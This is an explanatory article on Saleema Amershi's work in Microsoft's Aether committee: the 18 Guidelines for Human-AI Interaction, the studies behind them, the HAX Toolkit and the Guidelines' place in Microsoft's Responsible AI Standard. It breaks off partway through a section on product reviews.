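# Saleema Amershi's role in Microsoft's Aether committee and responsible AI programme

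## What is Aether, and what has Saleema Amershi done in it?

Saleema Amershi is a computer scientist at Microsoft who chaired the working group on human-AI interaction in Aether, the company's internal advisory committee on AI and its ethics. That group produced the 18 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, which Microsoft later recommended by name in its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for building AI systems.

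### The committee and its working groups

Eric Horvitz, a technical fellow and research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether, and Horvitz has chaired it. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, the name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and the founders wanted to bring together Microsoft's experts in AI, ethics, law and policy. Those experts recommend policies, processes and working practices for developing and releasing AI.

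Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020) says that Aether advises senior leaders on new questions that AI raises and gives teams across the company guidance on keeping their products in line with Microsoft's six AI principles. These principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Aether does not set company rules, so its guidance binds a product team only if someone with the authority to set them makes it a requirement.

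Microsoft's own sources differ slightly on when Aether began. According to the 2020 document, the company established it in 2016. Horvitz also gives 2016 as the founding year on his website but calls 2017 the committee's first year, and Microsoft puts the launch in 2017 on a later web page about its responsible AI work. Perhaps Horvitz and Smith agreed on the committee in 2016 and it started work the next year, though that is a guess.

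Much of the detailed work happens in working groups, which the main committee commissions on particular subjects. Microsoft listed six subjects in 2020:

- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility and explanation, meaning whether people can follow why a system recommends what it does
- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

In a case study from the same year, Jessica Cussins Newman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, described seven internal working groups, VentureBeat reported. Newman interviewed Horvitz and other leaders for the study. Her count need not conflict with Microsoft's six, since Microsoft presented those as examples of the groups "to date" and may have left one out.

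The groups wrote opinions, and Microsoft also credits them with software that its engineers and outsiders can use. This includes Fairlearn, a toolkit for finding and reducing unfair results in a model, and InterpretML, which helps developers see how a model reaches its predictions. The human-AI interaction group also produced a set of practical design guidelines for people building products.

### What changed in 2019

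In its first years Aether also reviewed sensitive uses of AI. In 2017 its working group on sensitive uses proposed criteria for which AI applications needed special review before release. These roughly covered applications that could seriously injure someone, damage a person's legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. Aether then set up the review process. The working group sent new or difficult cases to the main committee, which took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and an assessment of the trade-offs. Horvitz, who chaired the committee, says on his website that these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customer engagements and put limits on others. Newman's study gives some outside support for Aether's influence. As VentureBeat summarised it, the study found that Aether had helped craft internal policy on contracts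 with the US Department of Defense, but Newman too relied partly on interviews with Horvitz.

In 2019 Aether helped create a separate body, the Office of Responsible AI, under Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel. Several of the committee's functions moved there. Microsoft's 2020 document lists four tasks for the new office: setting company-wide rules and assigning responsibility for carrying them out, preparing staff and customers to adopt responsible AI practices, reviewing sensitive cases, and working on public policy. The office took over the Sensitive Uses programme and wrote the Responsible AI Standard, "working closely with Aether experts", according to Eric Horvitz's website. That account does not name the experts, so it does not show how much of the Standard came from any one working group.

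After the handover, Aether concentrated on giving advice about new problems. It does this partly through what Microsoft calls Laser studies, in which specialists from several teams spend weeks or months analysing a potentially disruptive technology and then report to senior leadership. Horvitz's website mentions two such studies, on pre-release versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and of OpenAI's GPT-4, both of which gave the product teams guidance months before general release. A 2019 project on tracing the origin of images and video led to a collaboration with the BBC, CBC and the *New York Times*, and later to an industry coalition that develops a technical standard for labelling where media come from.

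Amershi's working group could study a problem and write guidance, but the Office of Responsible AI decided what went into the company's rules and reviewed products against them.

A management structure has since taken on authority over products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council that Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead together. Its members include corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. Leaders in each division implement policy changes, and "champions" in the product groups help with the daily work. The Office of Responsible AI still runs the Sensitive Uses programme.

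It is harder to tell how prominent Aether remains. *Principles and approach*, Microsoft's current public web page on responsible AI, does not mention it. That is weak evidence of decline, because the page also leaves out the Office of Responsible AI. The committee also seems to have its own staff. The project page for Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* lists Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who worked on the Guidelines, as director of user-experience research and education at Aether.

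### Amershi's roles

Amershi came to Microsoft from the University of Washington, where she earned a doctorate in computer science after degrees in mathematics and computer science at the University of British Columbia. She had done three internships at Microsoft Research. In a 2020 interview on the Microsoft Research podcast, she said she had joined about seven years earlier, which would be around 2013. She was the machine learning group's first hire from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and she recalled that it took colleagues a while to understand what she was there to contribute.

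In that interview, from February 2020, the host, Gretchen Huizinga, introduced Amershi as the current chair of Aether's working group on Human-AI Interaction and Collaboration (HAIC). Amershi was then a principal researcher in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group. She said the work on the Guidelines had come out of HAIC. Microsoft's researchers published the Guidelines in 2019, so HAIC must have been active before then. It is not clear from the interview whether she already chaired it.

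By September 2022 Amershi was leading a larger team, Human-AI eXperiences (HAX), and still chairing the working group, according to a speaker biography on Researchr, a website that hosts conference programmes. HAX was a Microsoft Research team that built tools for designing AI products. The HAX Toolkit, which packages the Guidelines with other design aids, is named after it. The HAX team and the HAIC working group are easy to confuse because Amershi led both and they dealt with the same subject. HAX was a research team that reported to her, while HAIC was a part of Aether that included people from elsewhere in the company. One member, Kikin-Gil (2020), was a designer working on future versions of Office who also served on other Aether groups and gave a conference talk about the Guidelines.

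Amershi may have been co-chair of the working group rather than chair. The speaker list for Stanford HAI's *2022 HAI Fall Conference on AI in the Loop* (2022) gives her title as co-chair, and Horvitz's website describes Aether's working groups in general as co-chaired by experts in their fields. The other biographies may have shortened the title, or the arrangement may have changed over time. None of these sources names a second chair or gives the dates when Amershi took and left the position.

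Her current Microsoft profile describes her work with the HAX team as past and does not mention the working group, which suggests that she no longer chairs it. According to the profile, she still serves on the company's "advisory Committee on AI, Engineering, and Ethics", evidently another name for Aether. Her main job is now at AI Frontiers, a Microsoft research lab she helped found. She heads its Magentic team, which researches AI agents that work with people and with one another.

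The same profile gives Amershi too much credit, at least for the Guidelines, by calling her "the author" of both the Guidelines and the HAX Toolkit. The Guidelines project page lists Vorvoreanu, Adam Fourney of Microsoft and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington alongside her, and Amershi said in the podcast that she got together with "a large group of people" to write them.

### What the working group was for

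Amershi's case for such a group starts from how AI systems fail. She told Huizinga that better data and models are not enough, because a system can still do harm if its user cannot understand it or take over when it fails. Some failures are also unavoidable. Her example was a face recognition system that controls access to an account, where the designers have to choose a threshold for what counts as a match. A strict threshold locks out some rightful users, a loose one lets in some strangers, and no setting removes both errors. So the designers have to decide which mistake harms people more (here, letting in a stranger) and provide another way in for users the system wrongly rejects.

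She also counted mistaken expectations as failures. A doctor who thinks a clinical recommendation system is more capable than it is may rely on it too much, and patients could suffer even if the model works as its developers intended. Improving the model alone would not correct the doctor's belief, so she wanted designers and user researchers involved before a team chooses its algorithm. For example, if users will need an explanation to make a decision, the team needs a model that can provide one.

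Amershi described HAIC's task as working out how to design for such cases, which nobody yet knew how to do well. This meant writing new advice for product teams and fixing designers' existing methods. One of these is the "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a person secretly pretends to be the software so that a team can try out an interface before building anything. The test suits ordinary programs, but a person struggles to imitate an AI system's varied behaviour, so teams have to wait for a working model before testing the interface, and by then it is late to make changes. Amershi wanted people who knew both AI and user research to develop quicker ways of prototyping and evaluating these systems.

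The group also studied the attitudes of people who build AI. In findings that Amershi described, some respondents defended a hypothetical hiring system that was biased against women for engineering jobs, arguing that it reflected reality and that correcting it would only add the developers' own bias. Others held that AI is mathematics and so cannot be wrong. Amershi replied to both that a model is a simplification built from limited data, and that a system can fail the people it affects even if its calculations are correct. She called the work preliminary and gave no figures for how common these views were.

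Huizinga then suggested that the group was "a little bit putting the brakes on", and asked how much influence it had over the people releasing the technology. Amershi said that careful thought might slow some things down, but that the group was also looking for methods and tools that would let teams move fast with care, so she saw it as partly pressing the brakes and partly pressing the accelerator. She gave no measure of the group's influence, such as how many teams had taken its advice or a product that had changed because of it. The omission does not show that the group lacked influence, since a friendly interview on her employer's podcast was perhaps an unlikely place for such detail.

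Amershi described ways of persuading people, but did not claim that HAIC could make a team follow its advice. She had begun calling responsible AI problems "failures" instead of "issues", because teams push issues down their list of priorities and she thought they would feel obliged to fix failures before release. She also advised teams to set aside resources for such problems from the start, so that they could not later say they lacked time. When Huizinga pointed out that not everyone would comply with best practices, Amershi called for policies that industry and government draw up together, and for product teams with a wider mix of backgrounds and skills.

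## What did her working group produce?

The group's best-known work is the Guidelines, which Microsoft's researchers presented in May 2019 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The paper received an honourable mention there. The HAX Toolkit, a set of tools for applying the Guidelines, followed two years later.

### Why ordinary design rules fell short

Designers of ordinary software follow well-established rules, such as keeping an interface consistent and preventing errors. AI systems make both rules hard to follow. Microsoft's researchers pointed out in the 2019 paper that a phone keyboard may suggest different words after an update to its language model, and that a search engine may return different results to two people who type the same query. These systems also guess under uncertainty, so they will sometimes be wrong.

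Amershi told Microsoft Research that it frustrated her to watch product teams struggle without the advice that already existed on designing for AI. One practitioner told Microsoft's researchers that AI was "the most ambiguous space I've ever worked in". Two decades of guidance was scattered across academic and industrial circles. Much of it came from work on one kind of product, so a team could not tell whether advice that suited a chatbot would apply to other products. Some was too general to act on, such as telling teams to make their systems trustworthy.

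The Guidelines reflect Amershi's argument that responsible AI means planning for failure, since even a carefully debugged system will get some cases wrong. In the abstract of her talk *Toward Responsible AI by Planning to Fail*, she accepted that preventing harm deserves the attention it gets, but argued that companies should also identify unavoidable failures in advance and reduce the damage they do.

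A team would list the common ways its system can go wrong. The system may act when it should not, miss something it should have caught, be unsure, or be only partly right. Its users may also expect more of it than it can do. The team would then design ways for people to notice each failure and recover from it. Amershi said companies tend to address mistaken expectations with documentation, which nobody reads. She preferred to show people examples of what the system does well and to give them controls. Using the controls teaches people how the system behaves, and she thought it also makes them more willing to carry on after a mistake.

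She insisted on calling these problems "failures" as part of the same argument, but she gave no evidence that changing the word had altered any release.

### The 18 Guidelines

Each guideline is a short instruction that starts with a verb, followed by a sentence of explanation. The researchers sorted the guidelines into four groups by when they matter to the user.

The two guidelines in the "Initially" group concern expectations: "Make clear what the system can do" and "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". A fitness tracker follows the first by listing everything it measures. A music service that introduces a song with "we think you'll like" hints at how well it works, because "think" implies that the service may be wrong.

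Four guidelines apply during interaction and deal with the user's situation and society. Under "Show contextually relevant information", a system should display information that fits the user's current task and surroundings, such as nearby showings when the user searches for a film. "Match relevant social norms" covers matters such as tone, and "Mitigate social biases" means that the system's language and behaviour should not reinforce unfair stereotypes.

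The five "when wrong" guidelines follow most directly from Amershi's argument about failure. People should be able to call up the system easily when it has not acted, dismiss it when they do not want it, and correct it when it makes a mistake. "Scope services when in doubt" means that a system should ask or do less when it is unclear what the user wants. Microsoft Research's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* gives the example of Word's automatic correction, which offers several options when the right one is unclear. The system should also let users find out why it did what it did.

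The last seven guidelines, grouped under "Over time", apply to systems that change as people use them. "Learn from user behavior" means the system should adapt to the individual, while "Update and adapt cautiously" limits how disruptive the changes may be. "Provide global controls" lets users set what the system monitors and how it behaves in general, so they do not have to correct it case by case.

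The Guidelines can conflict with one another, so Microsoft's researchers did not intend them as a simple checklist. For example, a complex model that keeps learning from its user may work well, but its designers may struggle to tell the user how a click will affect the model's later behaviour.

### How the researchers made and tested them

The team began with 168 pieces of advice from Microsoft's guidance, other companies' products and guidelines, public articles and academic papers. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts. They then cut the list to 20 by removing concepts that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), suited only one kind of product, or applied equally to software without AI.

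Next, 11 members of the team tested the 20 draft guidelines on 13 AI products or features. They adapted heuristic evaluation, a method in which usability specialists inspect an interface against a list of rules. Each evaluator spent an hour looking for places where a product followed or broke a guideline. The exercise revealed overlaps. For instance, falling back on a human turned out to be one way of scoping services when in doubt, so the team merged those two guidelines. It also split a guideline on calling up, correcting and dismissing the system into three. It dropped advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning" because this mattered when building a model but couldn't be seen in an interface. The revised set had 18 guidelines.

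The main user study involved 49 people with at least a year's experience working in or studying human-computer interaction. The researchers chose 20 popular products in ten categories, such as email, navigation and voice assistants, and assigned each participant an AI feature of a product they already knew. Only two of the products were Microsoft's. For each guideline, participants decided whether it was relevant to the feature, looked for examples of the product following or breaking it, and rated how clear the wording was.

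The paper reports 785 examples, though 106 of them were only judgments that a guideline did not apply. Of the other 679, 313 showed a product following a guideline, 277 showed a product breaking one, and 89 fell in between. Participants rarely thought the guideline "Make clear why the system did what it did" was irrelevant, but they often found that products broke it, as when an online shop gave no reason for recommending an item.

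Participants found the guidelines on social norms and social biases the least clear. One did not see how a navigation app could be biased, while another objected that the same kind of app was designed as if all its users were healthy, because it offered no way to set a walking speed. The researchers took this as a sign that teams may need evaluators from varied backgrounds to spot such problems.

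After the study, the team reworded nine guidelines that participants had confused or found unclear, and asked 11 experienced practitioners to compare the old and new versions. The practitioners preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. Five of the 11 still had trouble distinguishing the guideline on what a system can do from the one on how well it can do it.

The study gives good evidence that practitioners can understand the Guidelines and recognise them in many kinds of product. It gives weaker evidence that each guideline matters, because the method encouraged people to find examples. Participants received a document of sample answers, and their gift card rose from $50 to as much as $70 if they supplied screenshots of more examples. The researchers also removed 73 "does not apply" responses because they judged that the participants had only meant they could not find an example,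 and reclassified another 20 as violations. The answers they quote support that judgement, but counting all 93 as given would have nearly doubled the number of "does not apply" responses.

The researchers report no example of "Scope services when in doubt" in the social networks and none of "Update and adapt cautiously" in the activity trackers, although they write that participants found every guideline followed or broken in every product category.

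The researchers recruited all 49 participants through internal mailing lists, and the 11 they describe as external were interns from various universities. They argue that company values would hardly affect how people judge whether a sentence is clear, which seems fair. But people with similar training and colleagues might notice similar things, and that is harder to rule out.

The researchers acknowledge that the Guidelines have limits. Voice assistants drew the most "does not apply" responses, and the team thought that high-risk products such as surgical robots might need their own guidelines. A system could also follow the guidelines on norms and biases and still seriously harm someone's life or livelihood. The study did not compare products that followed a guideline with products that did not, so it could not show that the Guidelines leave users better off.

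### How users reacted

A later study made that comparison, although its participants only read about the products. In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Tianyi Li of Purdue University and three Microsoft researchers, Mihaela Vorvoreanu, Derek DeBellis and Amershi, ran a separate survey for each of the 18 Guidelines.

Each participant read short descriptions of two fictional office products, called Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. To check whether following a guideline made up for poor AI performance, the researchers told one group that both products worked well most of the time and another group that both worked well only sometimes. Participants rated each product on seven-point scales for their feelings (such as being in control), trust and perceived quality. They then chose the product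 they would rather use and explained why.

The researchers collected 1,300 responses from crowd workers in the United States. Two surveys failed because the descriptions did not convey the intended difference. One of these surveys was about making clear how well a system works. Its two product descriptions differed by a single word, with one product offering designs "you might like" and the other designs "you will like". Many respondents missed the change or attached no meaning to it.

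The other 16 surveys yielded 1,043 usable responses, and in 904 of them (87%) the participant preferred the product that followed the guideline. The share varied a good deal:

| Guideline | Product that followed it | Product that broke it | Share preferring the product that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation for the charts it recommended | Offered no explanation | 98% |
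| Mitigate social biases | Showed CEOs and doctors of different genders and skin tones | Showed no women or people of colour | 94% |
| Support efficient correction | Let users adjust a suggested slide layout | Allowed no changes | 93% |
| Make clear what the system can do | Listed the kinds of feedback a presentation coach gives | Promised to improve the user's style | 86% |
| Match relevant social norms | Began its writing advice with "Consider using" | Began with "You made a mistake" | 74% |
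| Show contextually relevant information | Gave the meanings of acronyms used at the user's workplace | Gave a standard list from a dictionary | 61% |

The ratings were more mixed than the preferences. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in each rating came from following the guideline, and called an effect large if the figure reached 26%. Letting users correct a slide layout accounted for about 32% of the variation in how much control they felt they had. The acronym feature had no meaningful effect on any rating, and the effects of listing the presentation coach's abilities were small and not statistically significant. It rarely made more difference to follow a guideline when the AI performed badly than when it performed well. The researchers suspected that one sentence about the AI's performance could not reproduce the frustration of using a poor product.

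Some participants gave good reasons for choosing the product that broke a guideline. Some did not want software to monitor their work to time its notifications, and others wanted to see every definition of an acronym, not only the one the system had picked. A few liked the blunt writing assistant because it sounded confident. More worryingly, people trusted a product more when its description mentioned that an explanation was available, even though the description didn't give the explanation's contents. Li and colleagues warned that users might trust a system too much merely because it offers explanations, even uninformative ones.

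The Guidelines were likely to do well in several of these tests. A product with a button for dismissing unwanted suggestions will almost always look better than the same product without one, because people reading a description don't experience the clutter or effort the extra feature adds. The survey also tested only one way of applying each guideline, so the table does not show that explanations matter more than context. The researchers warned against comparing guidelines in this way. They took earlier research to have shown that the guidelines worked, and wanted to learn how each one affected people's views.

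The participants were fairly young and well disposed to AI, with 82% supporting its development. The analysis also averaged their responses as if they were one kind of user. Designers knew little about how different users experience AI products, so in *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) divided data from 1,016 people by five cognitive styles, including attitude to risk and motivation. None of these surveys followed people using a real product in their daily work, so the benefit to users in practice is still unknown.

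### The tools that followed

When teams applied the Guidelines, they ran into difficulties that better wording could not solve. According to Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, each later tool began as a response to one of these difficulties.

Teams often turned to the Guidelines too late in development. The researchers had chosen guidelines that an evaluator could check by looking at the interface, but following them could require much deeper changes to the system. For example, an application can explain a recommendation only if its model provides something to explain, and it can learn from corrections only if engineers have built a way to collect them. Practitioners told Microsoft's *HAX Workbook* team that many of the Guidelines were "based upon the engineering more than the design", and that a product would be too rigid if its specification had not allowed for them.

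The Workbook, which the researchers developed with more than 40 AI practitioners, is a spreadsheet for planning a new product or redesigning an old one. Designers, AI specialists, engineers and project managers fill it in together. They choose the relevant guidelines, set out what each would require of the interface, model, data and engineering, and roughly estimate the work. They then weigh that work against the benefit to users, decide what to do first and track their progress. The decision stays with the team, which may reject a guideline because it would take too much work.

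Other teams knew which guideline they wanted to follow but not how to follow it. To help them, the researchers studied hundreds of examples from everyday products and extracted common solutions, which they called design patterns. According to Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*, the Toolkit had 33 patterns covering eight of the 18 Guidelines when it came out in July 2021. The other ten guidelines had examples but no patterns.

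Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* lists several patterns for making clear what a system can do, such as a short introduction or sample outputs. These are close to what Amershi had recommended in place of documentation. A designer can explain why a system acted as it did by describing how it works in general, accounting for a single result, or letting users see what would happen if they changed something. Microsoft reports that designers tested the patterns and found them usable and useful, but gives no figures.

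The third difficulty was that teams discovered failures late, when they cost more to fix. For *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021), Hong, Fourney and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners working on language-processing products at a large technology company. Because of tight schedules and a lack of tools, these practitioners often built no prototype or tested only cases in which the AI behaved perfectly. Amershi's complaint about the "Wizard of Oz" test concerns the same gap.

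The Playbook turns her idea of planning for failure into a procedure. A team answers questions about its planned product, and the tool generates likely failures. For a search feature that takes spoken questions, these would include transcription errors and background noise. The team can then design a way for users to recover, and the tool explains how to simulate the failure with little effort for early tests. Hong and colleagues concluded that the Playbook had the "potential" to make teams consider failures as well as ideal cases, and to give designers, data scientists and engineers a shared way of describing them. They did not claim to have found fewer failures in released products. Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* page still describes the tool as a preview for language products, although developers can extend it to others.

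### Who did the work

Amershi is listed first among the 13 authors on the 2019 paper. In its announcement, Microsoft Research called her the lead researcher on the Guidelines and co-chair of the HAIC working group, so she held that position by the spring of 2019.

The Guidelines also draw a good deal on older work. Eight of the 18 correspond to principles that co-author Eric Horvitz published in 1999 for systems in which people and software share control. Daniel Weld contributed as a visiting researcher, and the other authors all worked at Microsoft. Microsoft describes the project as a collaboration between Aether, Microsoft Research and Office, so HAIC was one of several groups involved. The paper does not list each author's contribution.

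Amershi co-led the Toolkit with Vorvoreanu, and Microsoft Research's *The HAX Toolkit Project* traces the Toolkit to a collaboration between Microsoft Research and Aether. Matthew Hong was first author of the Playbook paper and Li was first author of the survey study. Amershi was listed last on both. In computer science the last place often goes to the senior researcher, which would fit her role as head of the HAX team, but it is weak evidence of how much of the research she did herself.

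## Where do the guidelines appear in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard?

Microsoft recommends the Guidelines by name at three points in version 2 of the Standard, which it published in June 2022. These points concern human oversight, systems that inform decisions, and managing failures. Because these are recommendations, a team can comply with the Standard without following the Guidelines.

### How the Standard works

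The Standard has four layers, with Microsoft's six AI principles at the top. Each principle has goals, which describe outcomes teams should achieve. Most goals have requirements, which Microsoft defines as steps teams must take. The bottom layer, "Tools and practices", contains recommendations that may help a team meet a particular requirement.

For example, goal A5, under the principle of accountability, is that people can oversee and control AI systems. Under requirement A5.4, a team must decide how to test whether people can do this in realistic conditions, and recommendation A5.4.1 is to have user researchers design the test. Each recommendation is numbered after the requirement it supports.

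In the public text, Microsoft (2022) sets 17 goals and makes 38 recommendations, of which 29 are about fairness. Three of the other nine are for the Guidelines, which are the only named tool or method to appear under three principles (accountability, transparency, and reliability and safety). InterpretML appears five times, but only under transparency and fairness.

### Who wrote version 2

Microsoft launched the first version of the Standard internally in the autumn of 2019, a few months after its researchers published the Guidelines. Version 2 took about a year to write. In the Reference Guide, its December 2022 list of influential research, Microsoft attributes version 2 to a core working group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers.

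Microsoft does not name the group's members, and Horvitz's website does not name the Aether experts who helped, so there is no public evidence that Amershi was in the group. She would have been an obvious person to consult, since she chaired or co-chaired Aether's working group on the subject. But her Microsoft profile claims only that guidance from the Guidelines and the HAX Toolkit "helped shape" the Standard. The profile gives her generous credit elsewhere, so it would probably mention a large role in writing the Standard if she had one.

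### Human oversight and control

Goal A5 applies to every AI system. A team first identifies the people who will run, oversee and troubleshoot the system. It then lists the features, alerts and training materials that these people need in order to understand five things:

- what the system is for
- how to work with it
- how to interpret its behaviour
- when and how to override or interrupt it
- how to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output

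Under requirement A5.3, the team must design those features where possible. If another company controls the interface, the team must give that company guidance instead. Recommendation A5.3.1 reads in full, "Follow the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction when designing the system."

Microsoft does not specify which of the 18 guidelines it means, but several match the list closely. "Make clear what the system can do" covers the system's purpose, and "Make clear why the system did what it did" helps people interpret its behaviour. The guidelines on dismissing and correcting the system, along with "Provide global controls", give people ways to intervene. "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do" should discourage people from relying on it too much.

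The Guidelines don't fully match A5 because the researchers wrote them for people who use a product, while A5 also covers staff who may only supervise it. For example, a hospital administrator who monitors a diagnostic tool for faults may need alerts and reports about its performance across all patients, which the Guidelines barely cover.

### Decisions by and about people

Goal T1 is narrower and applies only to systems that inform decisions by or about people, such as a tool that helps a bank officer assess loan applications. Requirement T1.2 covers both the people who use the output to make decisions and the people those decisions affect. The team must design the system so that both groups can understand its intended uses, interpret its behaviour well enough to make an informed decision, and remain aware of automation bias.

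Recommendation T1.2.1 repeats the sentence from A5.3.1. The guidelines on expectations and explanations are the most relevant here. For example, the loan officer could see which facts lowered an applicant's score and how often the tool gets similar cases wrong. Recommendation T1.2.2 is to use InterpretML, which could supply the content of such an explanation. The Guidelines are less useful to the applicant, who may never see the interface and depends on the bank to pass on the explanation.

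Explanations can also work against the requirement by making automation bias worse, since Li and colleagues found that merely offering one can raise people's trust. A team could therefore cause this problem by following the guideline on explanations. Microsoft partly guards against this by requiring teams to test whether people can interpret the output reasonably well. It says two studies influenced this decision by showing that its intuitions about what data scientists and non-experts find intelligible could be wrong.

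### Managing failures

Goal RS2 applies to all AI systems and aims to help fix predictable or known failures faster. Under requirement RS2.1, teams define predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and assess how each would affect people. For this step, Microsoft recommends Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method in which a team examines the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each.

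Requirement RS2.2 covers failures that are likely to harm someone. The team should design the system to avoid the failure if possible. If the team cannot avoid it, they must build a fallback and record how long people would need to start and use that fallback. The team must also give the people who oversee the system training and documentation for resolving the failure.

Recommendation RS2.2.1 is to follow the Guidelines "to help manage failures". Of the three recommendations, it is the closest to Amershi's argument that companies should plan to fail. The five "when wrong" guidelines apply directly. The Guidelines call for "efficient" correction and dismissal, but RS2.2 is stricter about time and requires teams to write down an estimate.

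Microsoft makes all three recommendations without conditions, whereas it recommends some other tools, such as Fairlearn, only "if appropriate for the system". But the public text does not require teams to record whether they followed the Guidelines, or why they did not.

None of the three entries mentions the HAX Toolkit, although Microsoft had released it 11 months earlier. According to a closing note, Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the public document, so the internal version may have included a link to the Toolkit beside each recommendation.

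### An illustration: the face-recognition lock

Amershi's example of using face recognition to control access to an account can illustrate how RS2.2 and the Guidelines might work together. Microsoft has not published this case as an application of the Standard, and the numbers and design choices below are hypothetical.

Suppose a team tests its lock with 1,000 attempts by owners and 1,000 by strangers. With a loose threshold, the lock wrongly rejects 10 of the owners' attempts and accepts 20 of the strangers'. With a strict threshold, it rejects 50 of the owners' attempts and accepts one stranger's. The strict setting therefore prevents 19 intrusions at the cost of 40 more lockouts. Letting in a stranger is the worse mistake, as Amershi told Microsoft Research, so the team chooses the strict setting. Both kinds of error remain, and the team has to plan for each:

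| Step in RS2.2 | The lock rejects the owner | The lock accepts a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the failure where possible | Ask the owner to move into better light and try again | Ask for a passcode as well when the match is borderline |
| Build a fallback and estimate the time it takes | Accept a passcode instead, which takes about ten seconds | Alert the owner on another device, with a button that freezes the account within a minute |
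| Prepare the people who oversee the system | Train support staff to restore access | Train support staff to freeze the account and find out what the stranger did |

The Guidelines help most with lockouts. A message about poor light explains why the scan failed. A passcode button on the first screen lets the owner dismiss the scan before it fails, and a global control could turn face recognition off altogether. Asking for a passcode after a borderline match is a way of scoping services when in doubt and also keeps some strangers out.

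The Guidelines help less once a stranger has gained access. A correction button is useful only if the person at the screen wants to correct the mistake, and the stranger benefits from it. The fallback is therefore to alert the owner on another device.

Following some guidelines could even weaken the lock. A stranger might learn how to fool it from an explanation of why a scan failed. If the lock learns from user behaviour by updating its record of the owner's face after each login, one wrong acceptance could make the next more likely. The team would need to give more weight to "Update and adapt cautiously", for example by updating the record only after the owner has also entered a passcode.

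### What Microsoft credits to Amershi's papers

Microsoft says Amershi's research also influenced how it wrote the Standard. Microsoft lists 22 works in the Reference Guide, and she is first author of two.

Microsoft says the 2019 paper on the Guidelines and "the thinking behind the guidelines" helped show how teams can put principles such as transparency and reliability into practice in a product's interface, "not only in documentation". It also credits the paper with making clear the importance of planning for failures. Both points match what Amershi argued in public, though her co-authors share the credit. Microsoft also cites a guide to failures in machine learning, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, as part of its approach to reliability and safety.

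The other paper, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), studies how Microsoft's teams build AI. Amershi and eight co-authors interviewed 14 software engineers, most of them senior, and used the answers to design a survey, which 551 people at the company completed. The paper describes nine stages of work, from deciding what a model should do to monitoring it after release.

They also identified three ways in which AI differs from ordinary software. Data is harder to obtain, manage and version. Adapting or reusing a model requires unusual skills. AI components are also hard to treat as separate modules, because changing one model may affect others in unexpected ways.

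Microsoft says the study revealed responsible AI challenges throughout the development process, and that many of these helped define goals in every area of the Standard. The company does not trace any particular goal to the study. The findings about data may have contributed to goal A4, on data governance, and the monitoring stage resembles goal RS3, on following a system after release, but these links are guesses.

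Microsoft is more specific about some other research, saying, for instance, that many items in a fairness checklist by Michael Madaio and colleagues became requirements. It makes no such claim for either of Amershi's papers, which suggests they influenced the general approach more than the wording of individual rules.

The Standard also draws on Microsoft's experience with its products. In 2020, an outside study found that speech recognition across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its own testing had not covered enough variety in speech. It says the Standard records the approach it then took to improve the technology.

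### Changes since 2022

Microsoft has since revised the Standard substantially. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI, based on the Standard. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on newer risks, such as systems that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. In September 2026 it announced that it had "re-engineered" the whole Standard, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. Microsoft did not name the employees or give the new Standard a version number.

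Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a structure that separates models, platform services and applications, and distinguishes developing AI from deploying it. Core requirements always apply, while others cover particular situations, such as using AI agents.

The online archive AGORA has an unofficial copy of the 2022 text, including the three recommendations, titled *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*. Its date of June 2024 might give the impression of an earlier revision.

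It is not clear whether the Guidelines remain in the current Standard. Microsoft's two accounts of the revision summarise the new rules without reproducing them, and neither mentions the Guidelines or the HAX Toolkit.

The subjects that the Guidelines served remain, at least in the new chapter on AI applications Microsoft obtains from other companies. Microsoft says that deploying these applications involves telling users what the applications are suitable for, designing the experience so that people interpret the output correctly, and discouraging inappropriate reliance. People who supervise an application must also be able to override or halt it. These duties closely resemble requirements A5.2 and T1.2 in the 2022 Standard.

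Microsoft may still recommend the Guidelines as a way to meet its requirements, perhaps in the separate implementation guidance that its policy, engineering and research teams maintain. But it may also have replaced them with newer advice. Its new policy on sensitive interactions, for example, requires techniques to stop AI systems from behaving as if they were human and sets limits to help users avoid emotional entanglement. The 2019 Guidelines offer little help with either problem.

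## What part do the guidelines play in product reviews?

The Guidelines can shape a product before reviewers see it, but neither the Standard nor the published Impact Assessment documents make following them a condition of approval. Reviewers look at results, such as whether a nurse can override a wrong prediction, and a team may get those results with or without the Guidelines.

### A product's path through review

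In its guide to Impact Assessments, Microsoft (2022) uses the example of a fictional hospital system called HEROS, which predicts how long surgery patients will stay so that staff can allocate beds. The guide covers only the Impact Assessment, and the Standard sets out the later steps.

The HEROS team would begin the assessment while still deciding what the product is for. The team lists the system's uses, the people it affects, its possible harms and its predictable failures on the template that Microsoft (2022) published with the guide. It also chooses one of five descriptions of the role people will play, ranging from only responding to the system's alerts to giving approval before the system can proceed. The team writes down its first ideas for reducing each harm.

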